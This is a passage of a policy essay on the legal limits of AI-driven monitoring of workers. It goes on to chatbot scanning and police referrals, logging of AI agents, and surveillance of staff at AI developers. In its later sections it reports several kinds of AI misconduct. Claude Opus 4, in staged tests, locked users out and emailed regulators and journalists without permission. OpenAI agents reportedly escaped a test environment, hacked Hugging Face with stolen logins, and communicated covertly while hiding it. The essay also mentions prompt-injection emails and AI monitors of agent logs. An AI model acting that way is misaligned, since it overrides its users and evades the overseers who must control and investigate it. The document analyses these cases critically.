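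The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments now before the European Parliament, could weaken that position. It would let employers refuse a request, or charge for it, if the worker is exploiting the right of access for purposes other than data protection. A study for the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed changes to four past cases, including those against Uber and Ola, and concluded that workers would have found it harder to succeed. This hypothetical exercise cannot show how often employers would refuse. But most workers who need evidence are already in a dispute, so employers could readily argue that the request has a purpose other than data protection.

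The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung wants the EU to reject these changes and to require every member state to let representative bodies bring data protection cases without an individual worker's instruction. Each state can now decide whether to allow this. Such cases would help workers who are afraid to put their own name on a complaint.

### Proving that software raised the suspicion

Even a complete reply to an access request may not show what first drew the employer's attention. Suppose a scanner flags an employee's angry message about a bonus. A manager then searches the employee's mailbox, finds a client list sent to a private address, and dismisses the employee for sending it. The dismissal letter would mention only the client list, and the employer could truthfully say that a person had checked the evidence and made the decision. An employer might also attribute its suspicion to an anonymous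 tip, which a worker can rarely check.

The employee's best evidence would probably be the order of events. If the software flagged the message at 10:02 and the manager opened the mailbox at 10:40, a judge could infer that the flag led to the search. But the employer may have deleted the flag before the case reaches a judge. Deleting flags quickly protects workers from later searches, but it also destroys the record they would need to challenge a past search. Employers could reduce this conflict by keeping flags in a locked log that managers cannot search.

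Aida Ponce Del Castillo, who co-wrote the study, told Turki that a worker can be right to suspect unlawful monitoring and still be unable to prove it. Courts could shift the burden of proof in response. In its 1989 Danfoss ruling, the Court of Justice held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. A similar rule for monitoring could require an employer that kept no usable log to prove that its suspicion came from a source other than the monitoring.

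### Fines and the GDPR maximum

The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of its basic principles, and half that for failing to carry out an impact assessment. Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined H&M €35.3 million in 2020, one of the largest fines for workplace monitoring so far. H&M's sales were about €22 billion in the previous year, so the fine was about 4% of the roughly €880 million maximum. The CNIL fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million in December 2023 over its tracking of workers through their scanners, and Amazon appealed.

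More recent fines for monitoring or using workers' messages and activity have been far smaller, such as €40,000 for the French real estate company, €50,000 for Lombardy and €420,000 for Autostrade. A regulator's total fines can be a misleading guide to penalties in this area. The CNIL reported fines of about €487 million for 2025, but €475 million of that came from cases against Google and Shein about cookies and advertising to consumers. All its other cases, including those about employees, accounted for the remaining €12 million or so.

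Regulators attribute low fines partly to the law. The GDPR requires fines to be proportionate as well as dissuasive, and regulators must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the organisation cooperated. The French real estate company was small, and Hamburg's commissioner gave H&M credit for compensating its staff. Regulators also lack staff. In a 2024 report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, many said that handling complaints left them little time to start their own investigations.

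Employers may argue, as Lombardy did, that they never used the data to check on anyone. Their lawyers point out that a breach can lead to more than a fine. Heuking's *CJEU on the GDPR in Court Proceedings* (2026) lists damages, orders to erase data and harm to the employer's reputation. These consequences mostly affect employers whose breaches become public.

### Damages and orders to stop

Under the GDPR, workers can claim damages for distress as well as for financial loss. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that the claimant must prove harm, not just a breach, although the harm need not be serious. Damages may compensate the worker but not punish the employer. The German works council chair whose data went to an American server received €200. In May 2025 a regional labour court in Hamm awarded €15,000, an unusually high sum, to a factory worker whom cameras had filmed almost continuously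 for 22 months.

American wiretap law can be more generous. If an employer unlawfully intercepts someone's messages, a court may award that person $10,000 or more without proof of loss. But few workers can bring such a claim over stored chats, because the law has exceptions for employers and defines interception narrowly.

A works council's injunction can cost an employer more than damages, because the employer can no longer use a system it has already paid for. If a German employer disobeys the order, the court can fine it up to €10,000 for each breach. The works council only has to prove that the employer began monitoring without its agreement, not that the monitoring harmed anyone. This makes an injunction the most practical of the four routes, but only in workplaces that have a works council.

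### A camera at the foundry gate

Courts could give employers another reason to comply by excluding evidence from unlawful monitoring. Germany's Federal Labour Court largely ruled this out on 29 June 2023 in a case about a foundry worker. His employer accused him of entering the site on a Saturday in June 2018, leaving before his overtime shift began and still intending to collect the pay. After an anonymous tip, the employer had checked footage from a clearly marked camera at the gate.

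According to *Germany / Federal Labour Court / 2 AZR 296/22*, a case summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, the employer dismissed the worker 16 months after the shift. The worker objected that the employer had promised, on signs at the gate, to keep recordings for only 96 hours. Two lower courts ruled for him, but the Federal Labour Court held that judges must normally consider footage from open surveillance that may show deliberate misconduct, even if the employer did not fully comply with data protection law. It sent the case back for a new hearing. In February 2024, Germany's Constitutional Court declined to take up a complaint about the ruling.

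In *Offene Videoüberwachung* (2023), the Bundesarbeitsgericht reasoned that open surveillance harms workers by inhibiting their behaviour and by creating a record that others might spread. It held that a worker who commits a deliberate breach in front of a visible camera does not deserve protection from either harm when the employer responds to the breach. German lawyers say that data protection does not protect misdeeds, a slogan quoted in ntv's *Unzulässig überwacht* (2026). Assuming in the worker's favour that EU law allows courts to exclude such evidence at all, the court would require a serious violation of privacy and would also ask whether fines and damages were "wholly insufficient" as sanctions.

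The ruling does not cover secret monitoring, so the court's 2017 decision to exclude keylogger records probably still stands. An announced chat scanner falls between the two, since it is open like the camera but much more intrusive. A German court would probably admit a flagged message in which an employee offered to sell client data, but it might well exclude intimate messages that a manager found by searching for something embarrassing.

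The Court of Justice confirmed on 18 June 2026 that the GDPR does not automatically exclude unlawfully gathered evidence. In the case, described in Digital Watch's *EU court weighs GDPR and digital evidence in employment dispute*, a German employer had used information from a former employee's private eBay account to claim damages for the alleged sale of company property. Judges must use only data that is relevant and necessary, but according to datenrecht.ch they need not weigh the parties' interests again each time they process it. Heuking notes that national courts can still exclude evidence after particularly serious violations of fundamental rights.

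### The French test of necessity

France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, used to reject evidence that a party had obtained unfairly, such as a secret recording. It changed course on 22 December 2023, in a case where an employer had secretly recorded meetings with a sales manager and used the recordings to justify dismissing him. The court held that judges may admit unfairly obtained evidence if it is indispensable to proving the case and the intrusion is strictly proportionate to that aim. The rule can also help workers, such as someone who has secretly recorded a bullying manager.

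A second ruling on the same day protects private chats in another way. An employee had left his Facebook account open on a work computer. His temporary replacement found insults about himself in a private conversation, which he passed to the employer. The court held that a private conversation cannot justify disciplinary dismissal unless it breaches the employee's contractual duties. It therefore did not need to decide whether the employer could use the messages as evidence.

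The French test gives employers more reason to comply than the German one, because it bars unlawful evidence when lawful evidence would have been enough. In March 2023 the Cour de cassation rejected unlawful camera footage of a nail technician accused of theft, because the employer said it also had an audit but had not produced it. However, an employer could benefit under this test from relying entirely on monitoring, unless judges also ask whether it could have gathered other evidence.

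### Whether unlawful monitoring pays

An employer that considers only money will monitor unlawfully if the gain exceeds the expected penalty:

gain > probability of a penalty × size of the penalty

In the foundry case, the employer asked the court to end the employment with severance of at most €50,000 if the dismissal was not upheld. If unlawful evidence saves an employer €50,000 and the penalty is a €40,000 fine plus €1,500 in damages, the employer comes out ahead even if the penalty is certain. If the chance of a penalty is one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed €500,000 to deter the employer.

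This example probably overstates the temptation, because lawful evidence would often have been enough and the employer also risks legal fees and bad publicity. But an employer can spread the cost of one fine over many dismissals. The German court's reasoning is therefore weakest where it relies on other sanctions, which are often small and depend on workers finding out.

Still, excluding evidence would be a poor substitute for larger fines. It helps only workers whom the employer accuses of something, not the thousands of others whose messages the employer also scanned. It can also let someone who harassed a colleague keep their job. Courts could reduce that risk by excluding evidence only when an employer deliberately concealed its monitoring or ignored a known legal duty.

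### Who can collect California's $500

AB 1883, California's ban on using AI to infer employees' emotions, carries a penalty of up to $500 per violation but does not settle how violations are counted. Barnes & Thornburg (2026) point out that the total could grow quickly if courts count them per employee, per use or per incident. If a firm scored the morale of 1,000 employees every week for a year, the penalty could reach $500 for one unlawful system, $500,000 for 1,000 employees or $26 million for 52,000 separate scores.

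It is also unclear who may collect the penalties. The official digest, a summary printed above the law, names only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors as enforcers. Yet the text published by GovBuddy lists "an employee" among those who may recover either a statutory penalty, paid to the employee, or a civil penalty, but not both.

The bill's history suggests that this wording does not let employees sue. Earlier versions had the same penalty clause and a separate clause allowing workers or their union to sue for damages, and the California Assembly's May analysis lists the two as different provisions. Legislators later deleted the right to sue but kept the penalty clause. The marked-up versions published by CalMatters show that on 21 August legislators also made it optional, rather than mandatory, for the Labor Commissioner to enforce the law. They removed a reference to section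 98 of the Labor Code, which sets out how the commissioner hears workers' individual claims.

The bill's opponents disagreed about whether it lets employees sue. California Hospital Association's *AB 1883 (Bryan, D-Los Angeles)* reports that the amendments removed the private right to sue, while California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) still said in September that employees could sue. The hospital association's reading fits the final text better. The penalty clause may be standard wording, since Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) quote nearly the same sentence from another California employment law. On the association's reading, an employee can receive a penalty that the state obtains but cannot sue under AB 1883 itself.

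Workers may also be able to enforce AB 1883 through California's Private Attorneys General Act of 2004, which lets employees sue on the state's behalf for many civil penalties in the Labor Code after notifying the state and giving it a chance to act. AB 1883 is part of that code and does not exclude such suits. Employees generally share 35% of what they recover, or $175 of a $500 penalty. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can bring their own cases under AB 1883 and seek much more, including an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees.

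## What the limits imply for AI systems that oversee people

Organisations also use AI to monitor people who do not work for them. AI companies scan what users type into chatbots, and firms record what their AI agents do, including the messages other people send them. In Europe, the GDPR already covers much of this monitoring, but labour law does not. Chatbot users therefore have no works council to negotiate for them, and a company that closes an account does not need the kind of good reason that a British employer needs to dismiss someone. The workplace limits make sense for these systems only to the extent that the reasons for them still apply.

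### Who may oversee

Labour law restricts employers partly because they have power over people who had little say in the rules. Anderson (2015) compares this power to a state's in her lectures *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government*. In a 2017 Jacobin interview, *Where Despots Rule*, she defines private government as rule by authorities who do not answer to the people they govern and treat the rules as "none of their business". By this definition, a state can be a private government too, and a company's government becomes more public as it answers more to its workers. For example, a German employer that must negotiate with a works council over a chat scanner is more accountable than a New York employer that only has to post a notice.

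The philosopher Seth Lazar asks similar questions about software that shapes how people deal with each other, such as search engines and social media feeds. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power*, Lazar holds that power needs a good purpose and must be exercised in the right way, and he asks whether those who hold it have the authority to do so. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, adds a requirement of publicity, meaning that people must be able to know how power over them works and to challenge it. Opaque software can make this impossible. Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, agrees that designing such software is a form of governing, so its designers owe people fair procedures as well as good aims.

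On this view, an organisation that uses AI to oversee people would have to publish what the software looks for, who reads flagged material and what may happen after a flag. People would need a way to contest decisions, and someone outside the organisation would need the power to inspect the system. Explaining a single flag to the person concerned would not be enough if the rules behind it stayed secret.

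One objection is that a company is not a state. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that philosophers developed their theories of legitimacy mainly for states, and that these theories are poorly suited to judging automated decisions. A bartender who overhears a customer planning a murder may call the police without any public mandate, but one who put microphones under every table would owe customers an explanation even if the microphones picked up only crimes. The need for legitimacy is strongest for permanent systems that cover everyone, as AI overseers usually do.

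Publishing the rules also helps people evade them, so a company could publish the categories it scans for and its error rates but show the exact thresholds only to an independent inspector.

### How much harm justifies scanning everyone

Under the proportionality test that European courts apply to employers, an organisation with an AI overseer would have to weigh the harm it wants to prevent against the harm it would do to the people it watches, and try milder responses first. For example, a chatbot intrudes less on a user by refusing to help plan an attack than by reporting the user to the police.

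Some legal scholars think this balancing needs firmer limits. *Regulating algorithmic management* (Adams-Prassl, Abraha and colleagues, 2023) proposes prohibitions alongside other safeguards, because automated management worsens privacy harms and weakens human control over decisions. *Regulating AI at Work* (Adams-Prassl, 2026) develops these proposals into eight policy options. Under these options, an employer could use an automated management system only if the employment contract strictly required it, a law demanded it, or someone's vital interests depended on it, and the system would still have to be proportionate. Consent and legitimate interest would no longer be valid grounds. Employers could not monitor private conversations or predict whether workers would exercise their legal rights, and workers would have a right to accurate decisions.

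If legislators applied the same list to chatbots, a company could act to prevent a planned killing, because the victim's life is a vital interest. Scanning private conversations for minor breaches of its usage policy would be much harder to justify.

The best objection is that the company cannot find the planned killing without scanning millions of harmless conversations. Suppose one conversation in ten million comes before a killing that a report would prevent. If a life is worth $13 million, roughly the figure American transport regulators use, scanning is worthwhile as long as lost privacy and false reports cost people less than $1.30 a conversation, and many people would accept that.

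But the same arithmetic can justify almost anything. If that one conversation came before an attack that would kill a million people, it would be worth spending up to $1.3 million to scan each conversation. Courts avoid this by requiring evidence that the danger is real, as the Grand Chamber did when it dismissed the employer's theoretical risks in Bărbulescu. They can also limit what happens after the scan. Even when the danger of a mass killing justifies scanning every conversation for signs of one, it does not justify searching those conversations for people who criticise the company.

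A system can also treat people badly without invading their privacy, as Aloisi and De Stefano argue about software that manages workers. They cite a study by Eurofound, an EU research agency, in which algorithmic performance monitoring was associated with more job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. Outside employment, for example, a benefits agency could use AI to check claimants' job applications, delete the text the same day, and still demand 40 applications a week. Proportionality should therefore apply to what an AI overseer demands of people as well as what it reads.

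### Consent from people who can leave

European law gives workers' consent little weight because they can lose their jobs for refusing. Adams-Prassl notes that the Platform Work Directive goes further and bars platforms from relying on consent. The same reasoning applies to a student whose university requires an AI tutor, or to a claimant who can reach the benefits agency only through a chatbot. Institutions that use AI this way should have to justify the oversight on grounds other than consent or offer an equally good alternative, such as a human adviser.

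Most chatbot users are in a much better position than employees. They can switch to another service in minutes, or run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company sees the conversation. Ignoring their agreement to monitoring would be harder to defend than ignoring an employee's, because nothing comparable to a wage depends on it. Tyler Cowen, an economist who responded to Anderson's lectures, argues that competition restrains even employers. EPI's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'* examines that dispute. Cowen's argument is stronger for chatbots, whether or not it holds for employers.

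It still has gaps. Switching helps little if the main competitors scan too, and it does not retrieve conversations the first company has already stored. Users also write about partners, patients and friends who never consented. Consent also requires people to know what they are agreeing to, and someone who uses a chatbot as a diary may not expect a stranger to read it.

An AI company could make consent more meaningful by telling users, when they open their first chat, that staff may read flagged messages and pass some to the police. The warning should matter most for routine scanning, such as for spam. When a user threatens to kill someone, the company's justification is the danger to the victim and does not depend on the user's consent.

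### When AI companies call the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company polices ChatGPT. Classifiers, reasoning models and other tools scan what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then read flagged conversations in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method and a time. It does not report users who threaten only themselves, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account of one of the resulting arrests.

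OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company did not disclose which countries received them, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

Users have more protection when the authorities approach OpenAI first. OpenAI (2026) requires governments to present valid legal process to get user data, unless someone faces death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. OpenAI went to the authorities on its own initiative more often in three months than governments asked it for content in the previous six months. The Stored Communications Act allows companies to disclose conversations voluntarily in an emergency, but it does not specify how they should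 decide whether one exists.

The same page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Federal law requires companies to make these reports once they know about apparent child sexual abuse material, whereas OpenAI itself decides when to report a threat of violence.

Anthropic also reports some users. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases from the late summer and autumn of 2026. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) covers the second, in which Florida deputies arrested a woman at home. The table lists both cases alongside two of OpenAI's.

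| Place and company | What the user allegedly wrote | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Palm Beach County, Florida (OpenAI) | That he would shoot his former girlfriend in her gym's car park and then himself | He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation |
| Espírito Santo, Brazil (OpenAI) | Plans, over two months, to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers | The authorities held him for 54 days and released him with an electronic bracelet; he denies guilt |
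| San Francisco (Anthropic) | That he had bought a rifle and that Anthropic's chief executive was his target | He said he was joking, and police had not arrested him by 4 September |
| Bonita Springs, Florida (Anthropic) | That she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office and had a new gun | Prosecutors charged her with a felony; she said she used Claude as a diary |

The first case is the best argument for scanning. The man, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, had typed threats into ChatGPT that his former girlfriend did not know about. According to Huxiu, detectives compared the chats with text messages he had sent her, so they also had evidence from outside ChatGPT. Staying silent can have terrible consequences. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to Tumbler Ridge, the Canadian town where a mass shooting took place, because the company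 had banned an account in June without alerting the police.

The San Francisco case shows why the procedure matters. Anthropic was judging a threat against its own chief executive and staff, and it contacted the police on a Tuesday about messages from the previous Friday. The delay may have been reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell because, as Brinsa complains, Anthropic's policies do not specify who decides, how quickly or by what threshold. An outside reviewer could check such decisions afterwards without delaying urgent calls to the police.

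In Brazil, the lawyer for a man whose messages OpenAI had given to investigators objected that ChatGPT's replies were missing. Those replies could show whether the man was planning a crime, writing fiction or answering a provocative question. A company that reports someone should preserve the whole exchange and make it available to the defence.

Scanning may also discourage people who have violent thoughts from discussing them. Huxiu compares this to the dilemma in Tarasoff, a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. The comparison supports reporting in some cases, but a therapist knows the patient, has professional training and can lose their licence, while a reviewer at an AI company sees only a transcript. Nobody has measured how many people now keep silent or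 take their thoughts to a service that does not scan.

The workplace principles would allow AI companies to scan conversations for serious violence if a person reads the conversation before anyone calls the police. They would forbid using the same scan to profile users' moods or politics. OpenAI lets users appeal bans, but an appeal cannot undo an arrest, so the user should at least learn about the referral to the police once the investigation is over.

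OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referral figures by country. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals that police judged credible after investigating, since most flags can be false even when the software's accuracy seems high.

### Models that report wrongdoing themselves

In the cases above, people at the company decided whether to call the police. In some tests, AI models have contacted the authorities without a person making that decision. Anthropic published a safety report, called a system card, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. According to the report, when Opus 4 had access to a command line, discovered serious wrongdoing by its users and had instructions such as to "act boldly", it often locked users out of computer systems or sent evidence to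 journalists and law enforcement. In one test, the model was working for a fictional drug company, found signs of falsified clinical trial data and emailed American regulators.

Anthropic had staged these situations, and ordinary users rarely give a chatbot such instructions along with access to email. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), such behaviour continued at low rates and mostly involved reporting channels inside the organisation. Kushal Agrawal and colleagues found in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) that the rate varied widely between model families. Models reported more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when they had a complex task or other obvious ways to respond.

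There is a serious argument for letting a model report wrongdoing. A human clerk who discovered that an employer was hiding deaths in a drug trial would arguably have a duty to tell someone, and in the EU the clerk could often go straight to the authorities with legal protection. If firms replace clerks with software that never reports anything, they also remove people who might have exposed the firms' wrongdoing. Wrongdoers also shouldn't be able to prevent a report by withholding consent.

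But a model is in a worse position than the clerk to make that decision. It may see a folder of strange results without the email that explains them, and it usually cannot go and ask someone. Someone could plant false documents to make a rival's AI accuse the rival of fraud. Copies of one model may work for thousands of firms, so a single flaw in its judgement could produce false accusations at all of them. A person who makes a false report can lose their job or be sued, but it is unclear who would be held responsible for a model's false report.

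Proportionality points to less drastic steps. The model can refuse to continue, tell the user why, and alert a person the firm named in advance. That person should not be someone the evidence implicates, so large firms would need a second contact, perhaps an independent ombudsman. This would preserve some of the clerk's value as a check on the firm without letting software accuse people directly.

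Anthropic has adopted a similar position. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 says it could in principle be right for Claude to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission. But for now Anthropic wants Claude to basically rule this out, because it does not yet trust Claude's judgement, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no system for handling such reports. Governments could change the last of these, for example by creating an office to check reports from AI systems before anyone acts on them.

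### Logs of what agents do

AI agents themselves need close supervision. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July 2026. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company's agents also communicated with each other without authorisation over the summer and tried to hide it. Investigators can reconstruct such incidents only if they have a complete record that the agents could not alter.

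That record will include people's messages. If a firm has 100 agents that each process 200 messages a day from staff, customers and suppliers, 90 days of logs will hold 1.8 million messages. An employee who asks an agent to summarise a team chat may add colleagues' complaints about their bonuses to the log, even if the firm's chat scanner excludes that channel.

Recording the agent's own commands is easy to justify, since it intrudes on nobody's privacy unless the commands contain personal details. Recording the human messages is harder to justify, but deleting them often removes the explanation for what the agent did. For instance, an attacker can hide instructions in an ordinary email, and an investigator who sees only the agent's response might blame the model for an outsider's attack.

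It would be better to keep the messages and restrict access to them. The firm could store them separately from the agent's commands, delete them sooner, and let investigators open them only for a recorded incident. Investigators would search by agent or incident number, and managers could not search by an employee's name. In Germany, such a log would probably still need the works council's agreement. People outside the firm should learn that they are writing to an agent before they send anything sensitive.

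Firms cannot completely separate supervising agents from supervising people. If a log shows that an employee told an agent to copy the client database to a private account, the firm will reasonably want to act on it. Purpose limitation can allow this if the firm announces from the start that it will use the logs to investigate serious misuse of agents. The firm should not use the logs to compare how polite or productive employees are, because it does not need those comparisons to control its agents.

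Firms increasingly need other AI models to read these logs because people cannot keep up with the volume. Firms should tell the monitoring model to assess what the agent did and ignore unrelated facts about the people in the log. Instructions alone are weak protection, so firms should also check the monitor's reports and delete any personal details unrelated to the agent.

### When there is no employer to hold responsible

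Labour law can require notice, negotiation and a fair reason for dismissal because workers usually know who employs them. It may be less clear who is responsible for an AI system that oversees people. One company may develop the model, another build a monitoring product on it, a third store the data, and a school or landlord use the results. Each can blame another when the system accuses the wrong person.

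Aloisi and De Stefano would keep employers responsible for the software they buy and also hold vendors accountable for its flaws. This works well outside employment too. Because a school or landlord chose to oversee people, it should answer to them, and it can then claim against the vendor. Otherwise a student would have to work out which of several companies caused a false accusation, probably without access to their records.

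This solution does not cover every case. Someone may download an open-weight model and use it to monitor a partner's messages, with no company watching or able to stop them. Criminal law on stalking and interception fits that situation better than rules modelled on employment. When an AI company scans conversations with its own chatbot, the responsible party is easy to identify, but the users have no representatives. A regulator or an independent board could do part of a works council's job, although neither would know the users' concerns as well as elected representatives know their colleagues' concerns.

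### Staff at AI developers

AI developers have unusually strong reasons to monitor their own employees. A thief who copied an advanced model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Employees' messages can also be useful to thieves. Heise's *Attackers were able to read internal chats at OpenAI* describes an intruder who read employees' discussions of their latest technology but did not access the technology itself. Some staff worried that China could steal information in the same way.

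Those employees are also among the few people who can tell the public when a developer takes dangerous risks. If they fear that software reads everything they write, they may raise fewer concerns, and outside evaluators may not learn which questions to ask. The public therefore has an interest in their freedom to speak, in addition to the employees' own interest in privacy.

OpenAI reportedly already uses AI to look for leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report by The Information, based on one source, that security staff enter a news article about the company into a custom version of ChatGPT. The tool can search internal documents, Slack and email, and it suggests which files or channels contained the published information and who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

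Such a search is more proportionate than constant scanning in that it starts with an actual leak. But it can expose someone who lawfully reported a danger. Access to a file is also weak evidence of having leaked it. If 300 people could open the file and one leaked it, a list of everyone with access includes 299 innocent people. A company could reduce the harm by searching access records before message text, and by having a lawyer outside the security team check whether the disclosure was legally protected before anyone tries to identify its source.

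A dispute at OpenAI shows that unclear rules may silence staff even without surveillance. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. According to ABC News, it said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct without disclosing specific reasons.

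The researchers reject this. Korbak says OpenAI told him that it objected to how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that the executive had granted the access for recruiting, that IT failed to remove it when Wang asked, and that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. None of these accounts attributes the dismissals to AI monitoring, and the public evidence does not settle who is right.

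The letter argues that the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak, because they might now lose their jobs for conduct that seemed normal a month earlier. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. European courts require something similar before monitoring begins. Clear rules would also help OpenAI, because they are easier to enforce than unwritten norms.

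California's frontier AI act protects certain reports made within the company or to public authorities. It does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients, so a researcher who tells METR about a problem may have no protection under the act. Legislators could add evaluators that a developer has formally engaged, at least for information relevant to the evaluation.

Developers could concentrate their strictest monitoring on the information that would be most dangerous to lose. The weights of a leading model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, while a written safety concern takes up a few kilobytes, so a limit on how much data can leave the company's network can help prevent theft of the weights without anyone reading messages. The limit would not stop a dishonest employee from sending an approved evaluator a one-paragraph description of a secret training method. Developers can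 reduce this risk by binding evaluators to confidentiality and recording who contacted them and when, provided that managers cannot use those records to punish people for raising concerns.

A developer should still be able to dismiss a researcher who gives away its secrets. But when the researcher's job includes talking to outsiders about the developer's own risks, someone independent of management should first check which rule the researcher broke and whether the developer had made that rule clear.
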